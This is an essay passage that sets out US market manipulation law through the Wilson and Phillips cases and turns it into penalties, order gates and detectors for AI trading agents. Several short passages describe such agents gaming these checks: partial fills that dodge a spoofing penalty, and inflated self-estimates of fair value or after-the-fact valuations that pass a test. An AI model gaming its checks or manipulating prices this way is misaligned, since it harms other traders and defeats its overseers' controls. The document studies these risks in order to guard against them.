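# Market manipulation law as a specification of forbidden influence for trading agents

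## How trading law separates predicting a price from moving it

Market manipulation is the unlawful act of pushing a price away from where honest supply and demand would put it, or of creating a false picture of trading so that others buy or sell. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices it for shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices it for futures, swaps and commodities.

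Manipulation is hard to define because every large trade moves prices. Someone who forecasts a rise and buys helps cause the rise, and regulators don't object. The law has to distinguish a trader who predicts an event from one who causes the event he profits from. For human traders, it can leave much of this to judgment, because a court can hear evidence about their intent. Developers of a trading agent, meaning software that chooses and sends its own orders, need a specification, which is a statement of forbidden conduct precise enough to use as a training penalty, a hard limit on orders or a monitoring rule. Legislators did not write manipulation law for that purpose, and much of it is hard to turn into a specification.

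### Orders, prices and price impact

Most exchanges run an order book, a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best available prices. The best-priced waiting orders trade first, and orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. The gap between the highest waiting bid and the lowest waiting offer is the spread. Market makers keep limit orders on both sides of the book and earn the spread in return for standing ready to trade. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most venues by the late 2000s.

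A small invented book shows what an honest purchase does.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 400 |

A pension fund with new contributions to invest sends a market order to buy 600 shares. It gets 200 at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03, and pays $6,011, which is $5 more than if all 600 had traded at $10.01. The lowest offer is now $10.03. The fund's price impact is the resulting rise in the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, from $10.00 to $10.01.

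Some of the impact fades as new sellers arrive. Some of it usually lasts, because other traders cannot tell why the fund bought. Two models from 1985, which Aldridge reviews, explain why. In the model of Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, a dealer knows that some customers are better informed than he is and sets a spread wide enough to cover his losses to them. In Albert Kyle's, an informed trader hides among uninformed ones, and a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders. The simplest version of Kyle's pricing rule is

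p = p₀ + λy

where p₀ is the price before trading, y is everyone's net purchases and λ is the impact of each share. A trader who knows that the asset is worth v, and who buys x shares, expects a profit of x(v − p₀ − λx). That is largest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ, so his own buying moves the price, on average, half of the way to the true value. Here prediction and influence are a single act: the price becomes more accurate because he moved it.

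"Do not influence the price" is therefore useless as a rule. An agent that obeyed it literally would send no orders that could trade, and if every agent did the same, prices would reflect none of their information. US regulators do not require this. Under CFTC guidance from 2013, a trader does not break the rule on orderly closing periods merely because his orders had a substantial effect on a settlement price. "Buying the board", which means taking every available offer in the book, is also ordinarily lawful under that guidance.

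Settlement prices matter because other contracts depend on them. The settlement price is the official figure an exchange uses to calculate what each party owes, and it often comes from trades in a short closing period. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) defines a derivative as a contract whose value derives from an underlying asset or variable. A future fixes a price today for delivery later. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a stated price, though some options pay a fixed sum if a price crosses a set level. In a swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on a price or rate. A linked position is a holding whose value depends on a price or event that the trader can affect elsewhere.

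Now suppose the pension fund is replaced by a buyer that holds an option paying $10,000 if the last trade of the day is at $10.03 or higher. This buyer sends its order for the 600 shares seconds before the close. The order, the fills and the price change are identical to the fund's, but by paying the extra five dollars this buyer receives $10,000 from the option.

This suggests a second rule, "do not profit from your influence", which would cover the option holder but also many innocent people. If the pension fund already owned 10,000 shares, the one-cent rise in the midpoint added $100 to their reported value. Kyle's informed trader gains when he sells at a price that his own purchases helped to correct. Economists at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, proposed a narrower definition to the CFTC. It required "anomalous price-making behavior", meaning trades that make no economic sense on their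 own, an intention to alter a price, and a profit in other transactions that take the altered price as given. A computer could at least attempt the first part of the test by checking whether the purchase loses money by itself while a linked position gains. In *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), the CFTC declined to adopt the definition and kept its practice of weighing all the facts and circumstances.

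### What the US provisions forbid

The main provisions are in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers securities, and the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and swaps. Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act deals with manipulating security prices, and section 10 is broader. Congress amended the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. It added a ban on spoofing, now in the U.S. Code under *Prohibited transactions*, and rewrote section 6(c), which the CFTC implemented through Rules 180.1 and 180.2. In the table, "scienter" means the guilty state of mind that fraud law requires.

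| Provision | What it forbids | State of mind | Price effect needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading, or raises or depresses a price, to induce others to trade | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell | No; active trading is enough |
| Exchange Act 10(b) | A manipulative or deceptive device in connection with a securities trade, contrary to SEC rules | Scienter; courts have accepted recklessness | No |
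| Commodity Exchange Act 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing: bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution | Intent; recklessness is not enough | No |
| Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | A manipulative or deceptive device in connection with a swap, a future or a commodity sale | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Commodity Exchange Act 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2 | Manipulating, or attempting to manipulate, the price of a swap, a future or a commodity | Specific intent | Yes, an artificial price; an attempt needs only intent and an overt act |

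Only the last row requires proof that anything happened to a price, and there the price must be artificial, meaning that it does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Elsewhere the separating work falls on deception or purpose. Section 9(a)(2) is a clear example. It reaches trades that raise a price, as the pension fund's did, but only if the trader made them in order to draw others in. Where motives are mixed, a court may ask whether the trader would have made the same trade at the same time and in the same manner without the forbidden purpose. (European Union law gives more weight to the misleading effect of an order.)

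Provisions that cover a wider range of conduct also tend to require a more culpable state of mind. Rule 180.2 can reach trading that involves no fraud, so the CFTC insisted on specific intent to avoid capturing legitimate conduct. Rule 180.1 is based on fraud, so recklessness is enough. The Commission defines recklessness as carelessness so extreme that the trader can hardly have failed to realize what he was doing. Section 4c(a)(5)(A) forbids a trader to "violate bids or offers", which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, and the 2013 guidance treats this as an offense regardless of intent. A programmer could copy that clause into an order check almost word for word, but the check would do little good because the guidance applies the clause only where no algorithm automatically matches orders at the best price.

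Lawyers disagree about whether a trader breaks Rule 180.1 by recklessly sending large orders that move the price but deceive nobody. Arnold & Porter's *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule* (2022) objects that a regulator relying on the market impact of large orders should have to prove that the resulting price was artificial. The article adds that in most such cases the Commission's own allegations pointed to actual intent, which it preferred not to have to prove. The objection has force because, without deception or an artificial price, little distinguishes a reckless order from a merely large one, and a developer training an agent on the rule would have no stated threshold to use.

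In 2011, CME Group, which operates futures exchanges, asked for a bright-line test under Rule 180.2 and complained of a "we-know-it-when-we-see-it" approach. The Commission kept the tests from earlier cases. That choice makes sense for an enforcer, since traders can plan around a bright line, but it means that a firm deploying a trading agent must write any machine-readable rule itself.

### Two kinds of trading agent

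Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the order book and its own cash and holdings, acts by placing, changing or canceling an order, and receives a reward, typically the change in the value of its account. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later ones. The agent tries actions, some at random, and more often repeats those that earned higher rewards. A dollar of profit earns the same reward whether the agent made it by predicting the price or by moving it. An agent trained on a replay of historical prices cannot learn to profit from moving them, because its orders change nothing. In a live market, or a simulator whose other traders respond, moving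 the price can be profitable, and training will then reinforce it. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl warn in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that such autonomous systems could manipulate markets or tacitly collude regardless of their makers' intentions.

A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a model trained on text, which a developer connects to tools for reading news, checking positions and sending orders. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong 2026) describes such systems as taking in information, reasoning over objectives and generating or executing actions. The model receives its instructions and the latest data as text, writes a request to use a tool, reads the result and continues. The developer can include a prohibition in the instructions in plain English, but the model must then interpret "legitimate supply and demand" in each case, which experienced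 lawyers disagree about. Many such agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This text provides evidence about purpose that a numerical policy does not produce, although it may leave out whatever actually determined the order.

Neither kind of agent fits easily into the third column of the table. Manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. The lawyer Joe Hall argues in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that agentic AI threatens this assumption. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that scienter is hard to analyze in practice when no individual formed the relevant intent.

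### Three uses of a specification

A developer can turn a legal test into a training penalty by subtracting a measure of forbidden conduct, m, from the reward, r, so that the agent maximizes r − c·m, where c is the penalty's weight. The developer must then be able to compute m for every stretch of trading. In a simulator, the developer can observe everything that goes into m, including linked positions, and can rerun a session without the agent's orders to see exactly how they affected the price. That rerun is impossible in a real market. The agent may also learn to lower m while continuing the forbidden conduct. If m counts orders canceled in full, for example, an agent can keep spoofing without penalty by letting a few shares of each order trade. The CFTC has addressed this tactic among human traders. Under its 2013 guidance, a partial fill does not automatically excuse an order.

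A hard limit is a gate that blocks an order before it reaches the market. It can use the order itself, the current book, the clock, and the agent's holdings and open orders if it is connected to them, but it cannot use what happens later. A spoofing order and a genuine one are the same message when sent and differ only in the plan to cancel. A gate must therefore rely on substitutes for intent, such as a cap on recent cancellations or a ban on trading in the closing period while the agent holds a linked position. That ban would have stopped the option holder's 600-share purchase, but it would also stop an honest trader who needed to hedge at the close.

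Monitoring relies on a detector, which raises an alert afterwards. The detector can use the whole sequence of orders, fills, cancellations and later prices, along with a language-model agent's instructions and written reasoning. This comes closest to how the CFTC says it identifies spoofing, which is by looking at the market context and the person's pattern of trading, including how their orders were filled. But the alert arrives after other traders have lost money, and it depends on records that someone chose to keep. In 2011, a fuel marketers' association asked the CFTC to require logs from automated trading systems and notices of significant changes to their code. The Commission declined the request as beyond the scope of its rulemaking. Azzutti and colleagues favor combining rules that apply before the fact with rules that apply after it, and there is good reason to do so because gates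 and detectors miss different things.

Four questions connect the legal tests to these engineering choices in a given case. The first is what the trader influenced, whether a traded price, a settlement price, other traders' decisions or an event outside the market. The second is how the trader did so, whether through completed trades, orders never meant to trade, false statements or acts in the world. The third is the trader's purpose, and the fourth is what record would provide the evidence. For the 600-share order, exchange data answer the first two. Answering the third requires knowing about the option, which the order book doesn't show, and what the buyer wrote, said or programmed before the close. A surveillance system that reads only the order book will therefore classify the pension fund and the option holder the same way.

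## Bids that moved a settlement price: CFTC v. Wilson

In *CFTC v. Wilson*, a federal case about interest rate futures, the Chicago trading firm DRW Investments and its founder, Donald Wilson, admitted that they had bid in order to raise a settlement price. A higher settlement price made their own holdings more valuable. Although the CFTC knew about both the purpose and the holdings, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled in November 2018, after a trial without a jury, that it had not proved manipulation because it had not shown that the higher price was artificial.

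### The contract and its pricing flaw

DRW traded a future on an interest rate swap. The long side pays a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum, which never changes hands, and receives a floating rate that follows the market. The short side does the reverse. The fixed rate is the price, so a bid is an offer to pay a particular fixed rate. A long that locked in 3.5% gains if the fixed rate on new contracts rises to 4%.

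A clearinghouse stood between the two sides and revalued every position daily at an official settlement rate. The side whose position had lost value paid the difference, called variation margin, to the other side. Firms that arranged ordinary swaps privately generally made no such payments. Spafford and Stanaway explain in *DRW Decision Presents Significant Interpretation of CFTC Authority* (2018) that daily margin favors the long side, which receives cash when interest rates have risen and pays it when they have fallen.

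Suppose a long receives $1 million when rates are at 5% and later pays $1 million when they are at 3%. Over a year, the money received earns $50,000, while borrowing the money paid costs $30,000. The two margin payments cancel out, but the long is $20,000 ahead. Because of this advantage, which traders call convexity bias, a long should be willing to pay a higher fixed rate on the future than on a private swap. Some clearinghouses removed the advantage by adjusting margin, but the one that cleared this contract did not.

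The settlement formula did not account for the advantage either. If nobody posted an electronic bid or offer between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m., the clearinghouse generally used the rate on comparable private swaps. Almost nobody traded the contract on the exchange, so a single bid could replace that rate. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties*, filed in 2013, gives an example in which the private swap rate is 4.75% and a lone bid at 5% would generally produce a settlement rate of 5%.

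DRW's analysts studied the contract in 2010 and concluded that it was too cheap. According to the complaint, they thought the 10-year version should trade 140 basis points (1.4 percentage points) above the private swap rate. That September, DRW took long positions with a combined notional value of $325 million against two firms, MF Global and Jefferies, and waited for the settlement rate to rise, but it did not.

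### What DRW did in the settlement window

DRW first bid through a voice broker. After learning that the clearinghouse left voice bids out of the settlement calculation, DRW began bidding electronically in January 2011. By August it had sent more than 2,500 electronic bids, concentrated in the 15-minute window.

According to the complaint, between 2:51 and 2:53 p.m. on February 25, DRW bid for 250 contracts in each of nine maturities, or about $25 million of notional value in each. It canceled the bids a few minutes after the window closed. Its 10-year bid of 3.747% became the settlement rate, while the private swap rate was 3.539%. On a $100 million long position in the 10-year contract, that difference of 0.208 percentage points is worth $208,000 a year, or roughly $2.1 million over ten years before discounting.

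No one accepted any of the electronic bids. One firm came close to trading with DRW in February 2011, then backed out and paid about $850,000 to settle. The clearinghouse investigated, heard DRW's explanation of convexity bias and took no action. DRW closed its positions that August for about $20 million. The complaint alleged unlawful profits of at least that amount, but by the start of the trial the CFTC put the figure at nearly $13.5 million, as Raymond (2016) reported in *CFTC takes Chicago firm, founder to trial over manipulation claims*.

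### The four elements of price manipulation

The legal test comes from *Indiana Farm Bureau*, which the CFTC decided in 1982. To prove price manipulation, the Commission must show that

1. the accused had the ability to influence market prices;
2. an artificial price existed;
3. the accused caused it; and
4. the accused specifically intended to cause it.

The CFTC argued that an intent to influence the price was enough to satisfy the fourth element, relying on a shorthand version of the test from a 1987 decision. In September 2016, Judge Analisa Torres, who then had the case, held that the Commission had to prove an intent to cause an artificial price (WilmerHale, *District Court Judge Rejects CFTC Manipulative Intent Standard*, 2016). Judge Sullivan took over the case and held the trial that December.

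Nobody disputed the first element, since DRW was the only bidder. On the second, the CFTC's expert argued that the settlement rates were artificial because they came from DRW's bids rather than completed trades, but he offered no estimate of what the contract was worth. Judge Sullivan called the Commission's reasoning circular, because if every price DRW influenced on purpose counts as artificial, the artificial-price element adds nothing to the intent element. He also thought such a rule would stop anyone with an open position from bidding again. Without an artificial price, the causation element also failed.

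On intent, the judge found that DRW sincerely believed the contract was worth more than it bid and honestly wanted to trade at the rates it posted. The bids were binding, and the CFTC had no evidence that DRW ever made a bid it expected to be unprofitable. The CFTC had conceded that an honest desire to trade at the posted prices would defeat its claims. The judge concluded that the trading had a "legitimate economic rationale" and therefore could not be a basis for liability.

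The distinction between intending to move a price and intending to cause an artificial price is sound. A trader who thinks the right rate is 4.9%, and who bids 3.75% to lift a settlement rate of 3.54%, intends to move the price, but he expects the new price to be closer to the right one. Kyle's informed trader does the same when he buys an underpriced asset. To intend to cause an artificial price, a trader must also believe that the new price will be wrong.

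The evidence for DRW's sincerity is more mixed. Unless someone might accept it, a binding bid doesn't show that the bidder believes in the price. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) recounts that DRW knew few firms had access to the electronic platform and thought it unlikely that any of them would trade, so it risked little by bidding. DRW's valuation work before it bid electronically and the trade it nearly completed are better evidence.

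### Criticism of the ruling, and the reply

Aitan Goelman, who directed enforcement at the CFTC during part of the litigation, argues in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* that most traders can explain why the price they want is the right one, and most defendants can find an economist to agree. The government must then prove that the explanation is a pretext. He adds that the circularity comes from the law's own definition of an artificial price, and that past cases offer little guidance on which forces of supply and demand are legitimate, especially in thin markets. Sullivan & Cromwell similarly concludes that, if other courts follow the ruling, open-market trades that benefit a party's existing position in an illiquid market will not establish liability without further evidence of intent to cause an artificial price.

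Futures exchanges, clearinghouses and trade associations had already given the main reply in a joint brief, described in Clifford Chance's *U.S. Court Affirms Economic Realism and Rejects CFTC Bid* (2018). They warned that if the law punished every attempt to influence a price, even attempts that made it more accurate, traders would give up legitimate trading for fear of being accused. According to Zwirb's *DRW Investments Suit Forestalls CFTC Enforcement Action*, the finance professor Craig Pirrong defended DRW by arguing that the future and the private swap had different cash flows and should have had different prices, and that DRW's bids therefore brought the settlement price closer to fair value.

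The reply is convincing on these facts because the contract did contain an advantage that the default rate left out, and the CFTC offered no competing valuation. Goelman's objection would matter more in a future case where the market is just as thin but the trader's theory of value is much weaker.

The CFTC decided in February 2019 not to appeal, as Wendland notes in *CFTC Decides Not to Appeal the DRW Ruling*. The ruling applied the Commodity Exchange Act as it stood before the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act rewrote section 6(c), because DRW's bidding ended before the new provisions took effect. The four elements remain relevant under Rule 180.2, for which the Commission kept the older tests, but they do not determine what the fraud-based Rule 180.1 requires.

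### A criterion that a program could compute

Spafford and Stanaway restate the ruling as a possible defense for traders who sincerely believe their bids reflect supply and demand better than existing rates do, and who can plausibly explain their strategy. A program cannot measure sincerity or plausibility directly, but it can apply a narrower test of whether an order would be worth filling if the linked position did not exist.

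This resembles the first part of the Brattle Group's definition, which the CFTC declined to adopt. Ledgerwood and Verlinda, two Brattle economists, argue in *Derivatives' Roles in Manipulation* (2021, first published in 2017) that an act that is neither fraudulent nor uneconomic generally has a "stand-alone legitimate business purpose" and is not manipulative. If a trade loses money, they compare the loss with the gain on the linked position. A gain no larger than the loss suggests a hedge. If the gain is larger, the trade may be manipulative, depending on intent.

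For a bid to pay a fixed rate b on a notional sum N for T years, the stand-alone profit before discounting is

S = N × T × (v − b)

where v is the fair fixed rate. The order passes if S is positive after trading costs. Take an agent that is already long $100 million of the 10-year contract. The private swap rate is 3.54%, a reliable outside estimate puts the fair rate at 3.90%, and the agent considers two bids for another $25 million.

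| Bid | Profit if filled, ignoring the existing position | Gain on the existing position if the bid sets the settlement rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | +$375,000 | $2.1 million | Passes |
| 4.10% | −$500,000 | $5.6 million | Fails |

The first bid passes even though its effect on the existing position is worth far more than the new trade. It also passes under Judge Sullivan's reasoning. The second bid makes sense only as a way to raise the settlement rate.

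The calculation has to assume that the order fills. None of DRW's electronic bids filled, so a detector that looked for realized losses would have found none, however inflated the bids were. A penalty based on expected losses would be almost as weak. If the 4.10% bid had a 1% chance of being accepted, its expected loss would be $5,000, and an agent trained on profit would still place it to gain $5.6 million.

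Sometimes the order book alone is enough to show that an order is manipulative. Anthony DiPlacido traded electricity contracts during settlement windows, and the CFTC found in 2008 that his trading had no apparent rationale except to influence prices. According to Clifford Chance, the evidence included taped conversations and trades that violated bids and offers. A trader who violates a bid or offer passes over a better price, so he makes a worse trade than he needed to, whatever the contract is worth.

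But honest traders also accept small losses. The pension fund and the option holder each paid $11 more for their 600 shares than they would have at the midpoint price. For the fund this was an ordinary cost of investing, but the option holder had no use for the shares apart from the option. A workable criterion must therefore allow for normal trading costs and for needs such as investing or hedging, and the developer should record those needs before the agent trades. Even then the result is not conclusive, because, as Ledgerwood and Verlinda caution, a genuine hedge can look too large if the trade it was meant to cover turns out smaller than planned.

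### Who estimates fair value

Whether a bid passes the criterion depends heavily on v, the fair rate. If the fair rate is the private swap rate of 3.539%, DRW's 10-year bid of 3.747% on February 25 fails by about 21 basis points. Adding the 140 basis points that DRW's analysts had estimated gives a fair rate of 4.939%, and the same bid passes by 119. According to the complaint, DRW's staff had raised their estimate for the contract to 240 basis points by November 2010. Such a revision may be honest, since models of thinly traded contracts are rough, but it would have allowed bids one percentage point higher to pass.

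A trading agent that supplies its own v can defeat the test without any plan to deceive. Suppose a developer penalizes the amount by which each bid exceeds the agent's own estimate of fair value. The agent can avoid the penalty by bidding less, which gives up the settlement gain, or by raising its estimate, which keeps it, so training to maximize reward will favor the higher estimate. A language-model agent could reach the same result by choosing a bid first and then writing a persuasive valuation without an economist's help.

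The estimate should therefore come from a separate model that is not rewarded for the agent's profits and has no information about its holdings, and the developer should log it before the order goes out. The agent's own valuation is still useful evidence of intent, because the developer can check whether the agent's other trades are consistent with it. For example, an agent that values a contract at 3.90% when it bids in the settlement window should not be selling the same contract at 3.70% in the morning.

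An independent estimate can still be wrong. The private swap rate was independent of DRW but, on the court's findings, too low. A gate that used it as fair value would have blocked the bids that the judge credited with improving the price. A developer could instead block only bids above a range of reasonable estimates, but a range that reached 240 basis points above the swap rate would have allowed all of DRW's bids, the highest of which was about 101 basis points above it. The range will usually be widest in thin markets, where a single bid can set the settlement price.

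## Trades that triggered a $20 million option: United States v. Phillips

The jury that convicted the hedge fund manager Neil Phillips of commodities fraud in October 2023 had to decide whether he would have bought South African rand in the same way without an unlawful purpose. This but-for test doesn't require a jury to decide what the rand was worth, so it avoids the dispute over fair value that decided *Wilson*. A developer can restate the test as a comparison between two rewards. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, approved the test in *United States v. Phillips* (2025).

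### A correct prediction and a barrier

Phillips co-founded Glen Point Capital, a British hedge fund. In October 2017, a dollar bought about 14 rand. Phillips expected Cyril Ramaphosa to win the leadership of South Africa's ruling party that December and the rand to strengthen. His fund paid about $2 million for a one-touch barrier option, which would pay $20 million if the rate fell below 12.50 rand per dollar at any moment before the option expired on January 2, 2018. JPMorgan, the fund's broker, owed the fund the payment, but a chain of matching contracts passed the loss to Morgan Stanley.

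Ramaphosa won on December 18. The rate dropped to 12.52 that day, then climbed back to around 12.80. Two days later Phillips told an employee, Phil Costa, to push the rate through 12.50 that night if it reached 12.55, but it never got that low.

Phillips tried again on the night of December 25, when the American and European markets were closed and few people were trading. From South Africa, he messaged a banker in Singapore and told him to sell dollars for rand at whatever price buyers were bidding. He wrote that his "aim" was to "trade thru" 12.50. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Phillips's lawyers Fisher, Hecker and colleagues, reprints the March 2024 opinion in which the trial judge, Lewis Liman, described the orders.

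| Dollars ordered sold (millions) | Running total (millions) | Lowest rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 12.5675 |
| 50, then 50, then up to 200 | 325 | 12.5075, with 25 still to sell |
| 100 | 425 | 12.5050 |
| 100 | 525 | 12.5025, with 10 still to sell |
| 100 | 625 | 12.5000 |
| 100 | 725 | 12.4990 |

As soon as the rate reached 12.499, Phillips told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price. He had sold $725 million for about 9 billion rand in less than an hour. Some of the rand came from Morgan Stanley, which was selling it to hedge its exposure to the option.

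The rate quickly rebounded to 12.545. A few hours later, Phillips told Costa that they would have to sell the rand at some point, but that he did not want to put pressure on the rate. By December 28 the rate had fallen to 12.2678, close to the barrier of a second option, which would pay $10 million at 12.25. Costa had a trader sell more dollars, and the rate crossed the barrier after the trader had sold $35 million. The fund then sold most of its rand.

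### What the trades cost

Suppose Phillips had bought his dollars back as soon as the rate rebounded. If he sold D dollars at an average rate of a, and bought dollars back at a rate of b, the round trip would have cost

D × (1 − a/b)

With D at $725 million, a at 12.53 and b at 12.545, the cost is about $870,000. Judging by the order record, the average rate was probably somewhat lower. If the rate fell evenly from 12.58 to 12.5075 over the first $300 million and stayed near 12.5025 for the rest, the average was about 12.52 and the cost about $1.5 million. Even if he had sold every dollar at 12.499, the lowest rate of the night, he would have lost only $2.7 million to collect $20 million.

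These figures exclude fees and assume that Phillips could have bought back $725 million at 12.545 without moving the rate. He probably could not have done so in such a thin market, so an immediate exit would have cost more. But he waited, and at the December 28 rate he had a paper gain of roughly $15 million on the rand he had bought at about 12.52.

A detector that looks for money-losing trades would therefore have missed this one, which was profitable. The criterion drawn from *Wilson*, whether an order is worth filling without the linked position, does not settle the case either. A trader who expected the rate to reach 12.27 within days could sincerely consider 12.52 a bargain, and Phillips had been betting on a stronger rand since October. But his forecast does not explain why he bought in the middle of a holiday night, took any price on offer and stopped at 12.499.

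### What the jury had to decide

Prosecutors charged Phillips under Rule 180.1, the fraud-based rule. Judge Liman told the jurors that an act is manipulative if it is designed to deceive others by "sending a false pricing signal to the market". Traders ordinarily assume that an exchange rate reflects supply and demand. When they see heavy buying of rand, they infer that the buyer wants rand, which is wrong if the buyer only wants the rate to reach a certain level.

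Judge Liman acknowledged in his 2024 opinion that this language does not define manipulation. A false signal seems to be the effect of a manipulative trade rather than its defining feature, and a court cannot call demand "natural" without first deciding what that means in a financial market. He found a workable rule in *SEC v. Masri*, a 2007 decision that requires the government to prove that the defendant would not have made the trade without manipulative intent.

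He then explained to the jurors how the rule applies to a trader who has a legitimate purpose but also means to mislead. The transaction is manipulative unless the trader would have made it "at the same time and in the same manner" for the legitimate purpose alone. Because the test covers timing and manner, a trader who would have bought $200 million of rand over an ordinary week cannot use that plan to excuse buying $725 million in an hour on a holiday.

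Knowing that a trade will move the price is not enough to make it manipulation. Judge Liman gave the example of a trader who wants a large position and thinks it efficient to buy quickly before an expected price rise. She knows that her purchases will raise the value of what she already owns, and she welcomes it, but her trades are lawful if she would have made them regardless of that effect. By the same reasoning, a trading agent's forecast of its own price impact, which any agent needs to fill large orders cheaply, is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

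The but-for test was part of the definition of the act. In a separate instruction, Judge Liman required the jurors to find that Phillips acted knowingly, willfully and with intent to defraud a counterparty, and that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Because the two are separate, a developer can apply the definition of the act to software without deciding whether software can know the law.

### The "replacing delta" defense

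Phillips said he had a legitimate reason to buy rand. An option's delta is the size of the currency position that would gain or lose as much as the option does when the exchange rate moves slightly. Glen Point's risk report of December 22 listed the delta of the 12.50 option as $759 million. That exposure to the rand would disappear once the option paid out or expired. A defense expert testified that Phillips could have been buying rand to replace it, and the amount he bought was close to $759 million.

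The government disputed that Phillips was replacing delta. The fund's former head trader could not recall it ever doing so in this way. Earlier in December, Phillips had removed the deltas of some other options from the risk report. A government expert calculated that the trades increased exposure across the fund's whole portfolio by about $400 million. A trader replacing exposure would also have started with a target amount and kept what he bought, but Phillips began with an order for $25 million, bought more only when the rate failed to break 12.50, and wanted to get rid of the rand within hours.

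The defense explained the timing by pointing to a Christmas sermon in which the Archbishop of Cape Town urged a quick handover of power to Ramaphosa. But on December 23 a newspaper had already described what the sermon was expected to say. Judge Liman also noticed that the two explanations conflict, since a sermon important enough to change the outlook for the rand would have made the December 22 delta out of date.

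The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud and acquitted him of conspiracy. He had already spent a month in a Spanish prison, and Judge Liman sentenced him to time served, two years of supervised release and a $1 million fine.

### Sole intent, artificial prices and the appeals

On appeal, Phillips argued that the but-for test was too easy to satisfy and that the jury should have had to find that deception was his sole intent. The Second Circuit disagreed in September 2025, reasoning that fraud usually requires only that deception be one of the defendant's purposes, and that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to require sole intent. The court added that the instructions as a whole were nearly the same as those Phillips had requested, because they also required willfulness and intent to defraud.

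Phillips's lawyers raised a good counterexample, the iceberg order, which reveals only a small part of a large trade at a time. Traders use iceberg orders partly to hide how much they want to trade, so a literal but-for test might condemn a routine practice. The court answered that an iceberg order is criminal only if prosecutors prove fraudulent intent and willfulness. That requirement protects human traders, but it would be missing from a program that applied only the but-for test.

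Phillips also argued that the jury could convict him only if it found that he had created an artificial price, as the four-element test used in *Wilson* requires. The court held that Rule 180.1 has no such element, though the four elements still apply under Rule 180.2. Congress modeled the statute underlying Rule 180.1 on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, and courts had already held that section 10(b) does not require the government to prove an effect on price. A trader can therefore violate Rule 180.1 by buying on the open market at prices that willing sellers accept, and his purpose may be the only difference between those trades and lawful ones.

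Phillips then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Fisher and colleagues argued that Congress had exempted immediate exchanges of currency from the Commodity Exchange Act, and that the Act should not apply to a foreign trader who did not know that an American firm was on the other side. The Court refused without comment on June 22 (US Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the ruling below, and the petition had not challenged the but-for test, so Lambert (2026), in the trade-press report *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, goes too far in treating the refusal as full backing for the appeals court. Lambert is more reliable on opinion among currency traders. He finds it hard to name anyone who thinks Phillips behaved properly, and notes that the industry's code of conduct already discouraged triggering barriers.

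### The but-for test as a comparison of rewards

A court applying the but-for test has to imagine the trader without his unlawful purpose. A developer can instead change what a trading agent is rewarded for. Let a stand for the agent's orders, P(a) for the path that prices follow when it sends them, and P(0) for the path they would have followed without them. G(a) is the agent's profit on the orders themselves, at the prices it really paid, and L is the payoff of the linked option, which depends on the price path. The function u allows for an aversion to risk, and E is the expected value given what the agent knows when it trades. The real objective is

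E[u(G(a) + L(P(a)))]

and the comparison objective is

E[u(G(a) + L(P(0)))]

The two objectives differ only in that the second values the option on a price path without the agent's own trades. If the orders that are best under the first objective are not best under the second, the agent chose them because they could change what the option paid.

With the *Phillips* figures, an agent can either sell $725 million at a cost of $1.5 million or wait. Let q be the chance that the rate falls below 12.50 before the option expires if the agent waits. We ignore risk aversion and any later gain or loss on the rand.

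| Choice | Real objective ($ millions) | Comparison objective ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell dollars until the option triggers | 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 | 20q − 1.5 |
| Wait | 20q | 20q |

Under the real objective the agent sells unless q is above 92.5%. Under the comparison objective it waits, whatever q is.

The formula deliberately keeps the agent's price impact on its own purchases in G(a), and it keeps the option in the comparison objective. A comparison that left out the price impact would flag ordinary order-splitting, including iceberg orders, because an agent that ignored this cost would have no reason to break up a large order. Any currency left over at the end should be valued on the path without the agent's trades, because otherwise the agent could profit by marking up its own holdings. If the developer deleted the option, a hedge against it would look pointless and therefore suspicious,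 even though a risk-averse agent may have good reason to hedge.

The expected value must also use only what the agent knew at the time. On December 28, 2017, the rate was far below 12.50 and the option still had days left before it expired. If the rate would have fallen that far without Phillips's trades, the option would have paid anyway, and a detector that calculated L(P(0)) from later prices would show no gain from triggering it. But on the night of December 25, Phillips did not know the rate would fall, and he spent heavily to make the payment certain.

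### Path-specific objectives

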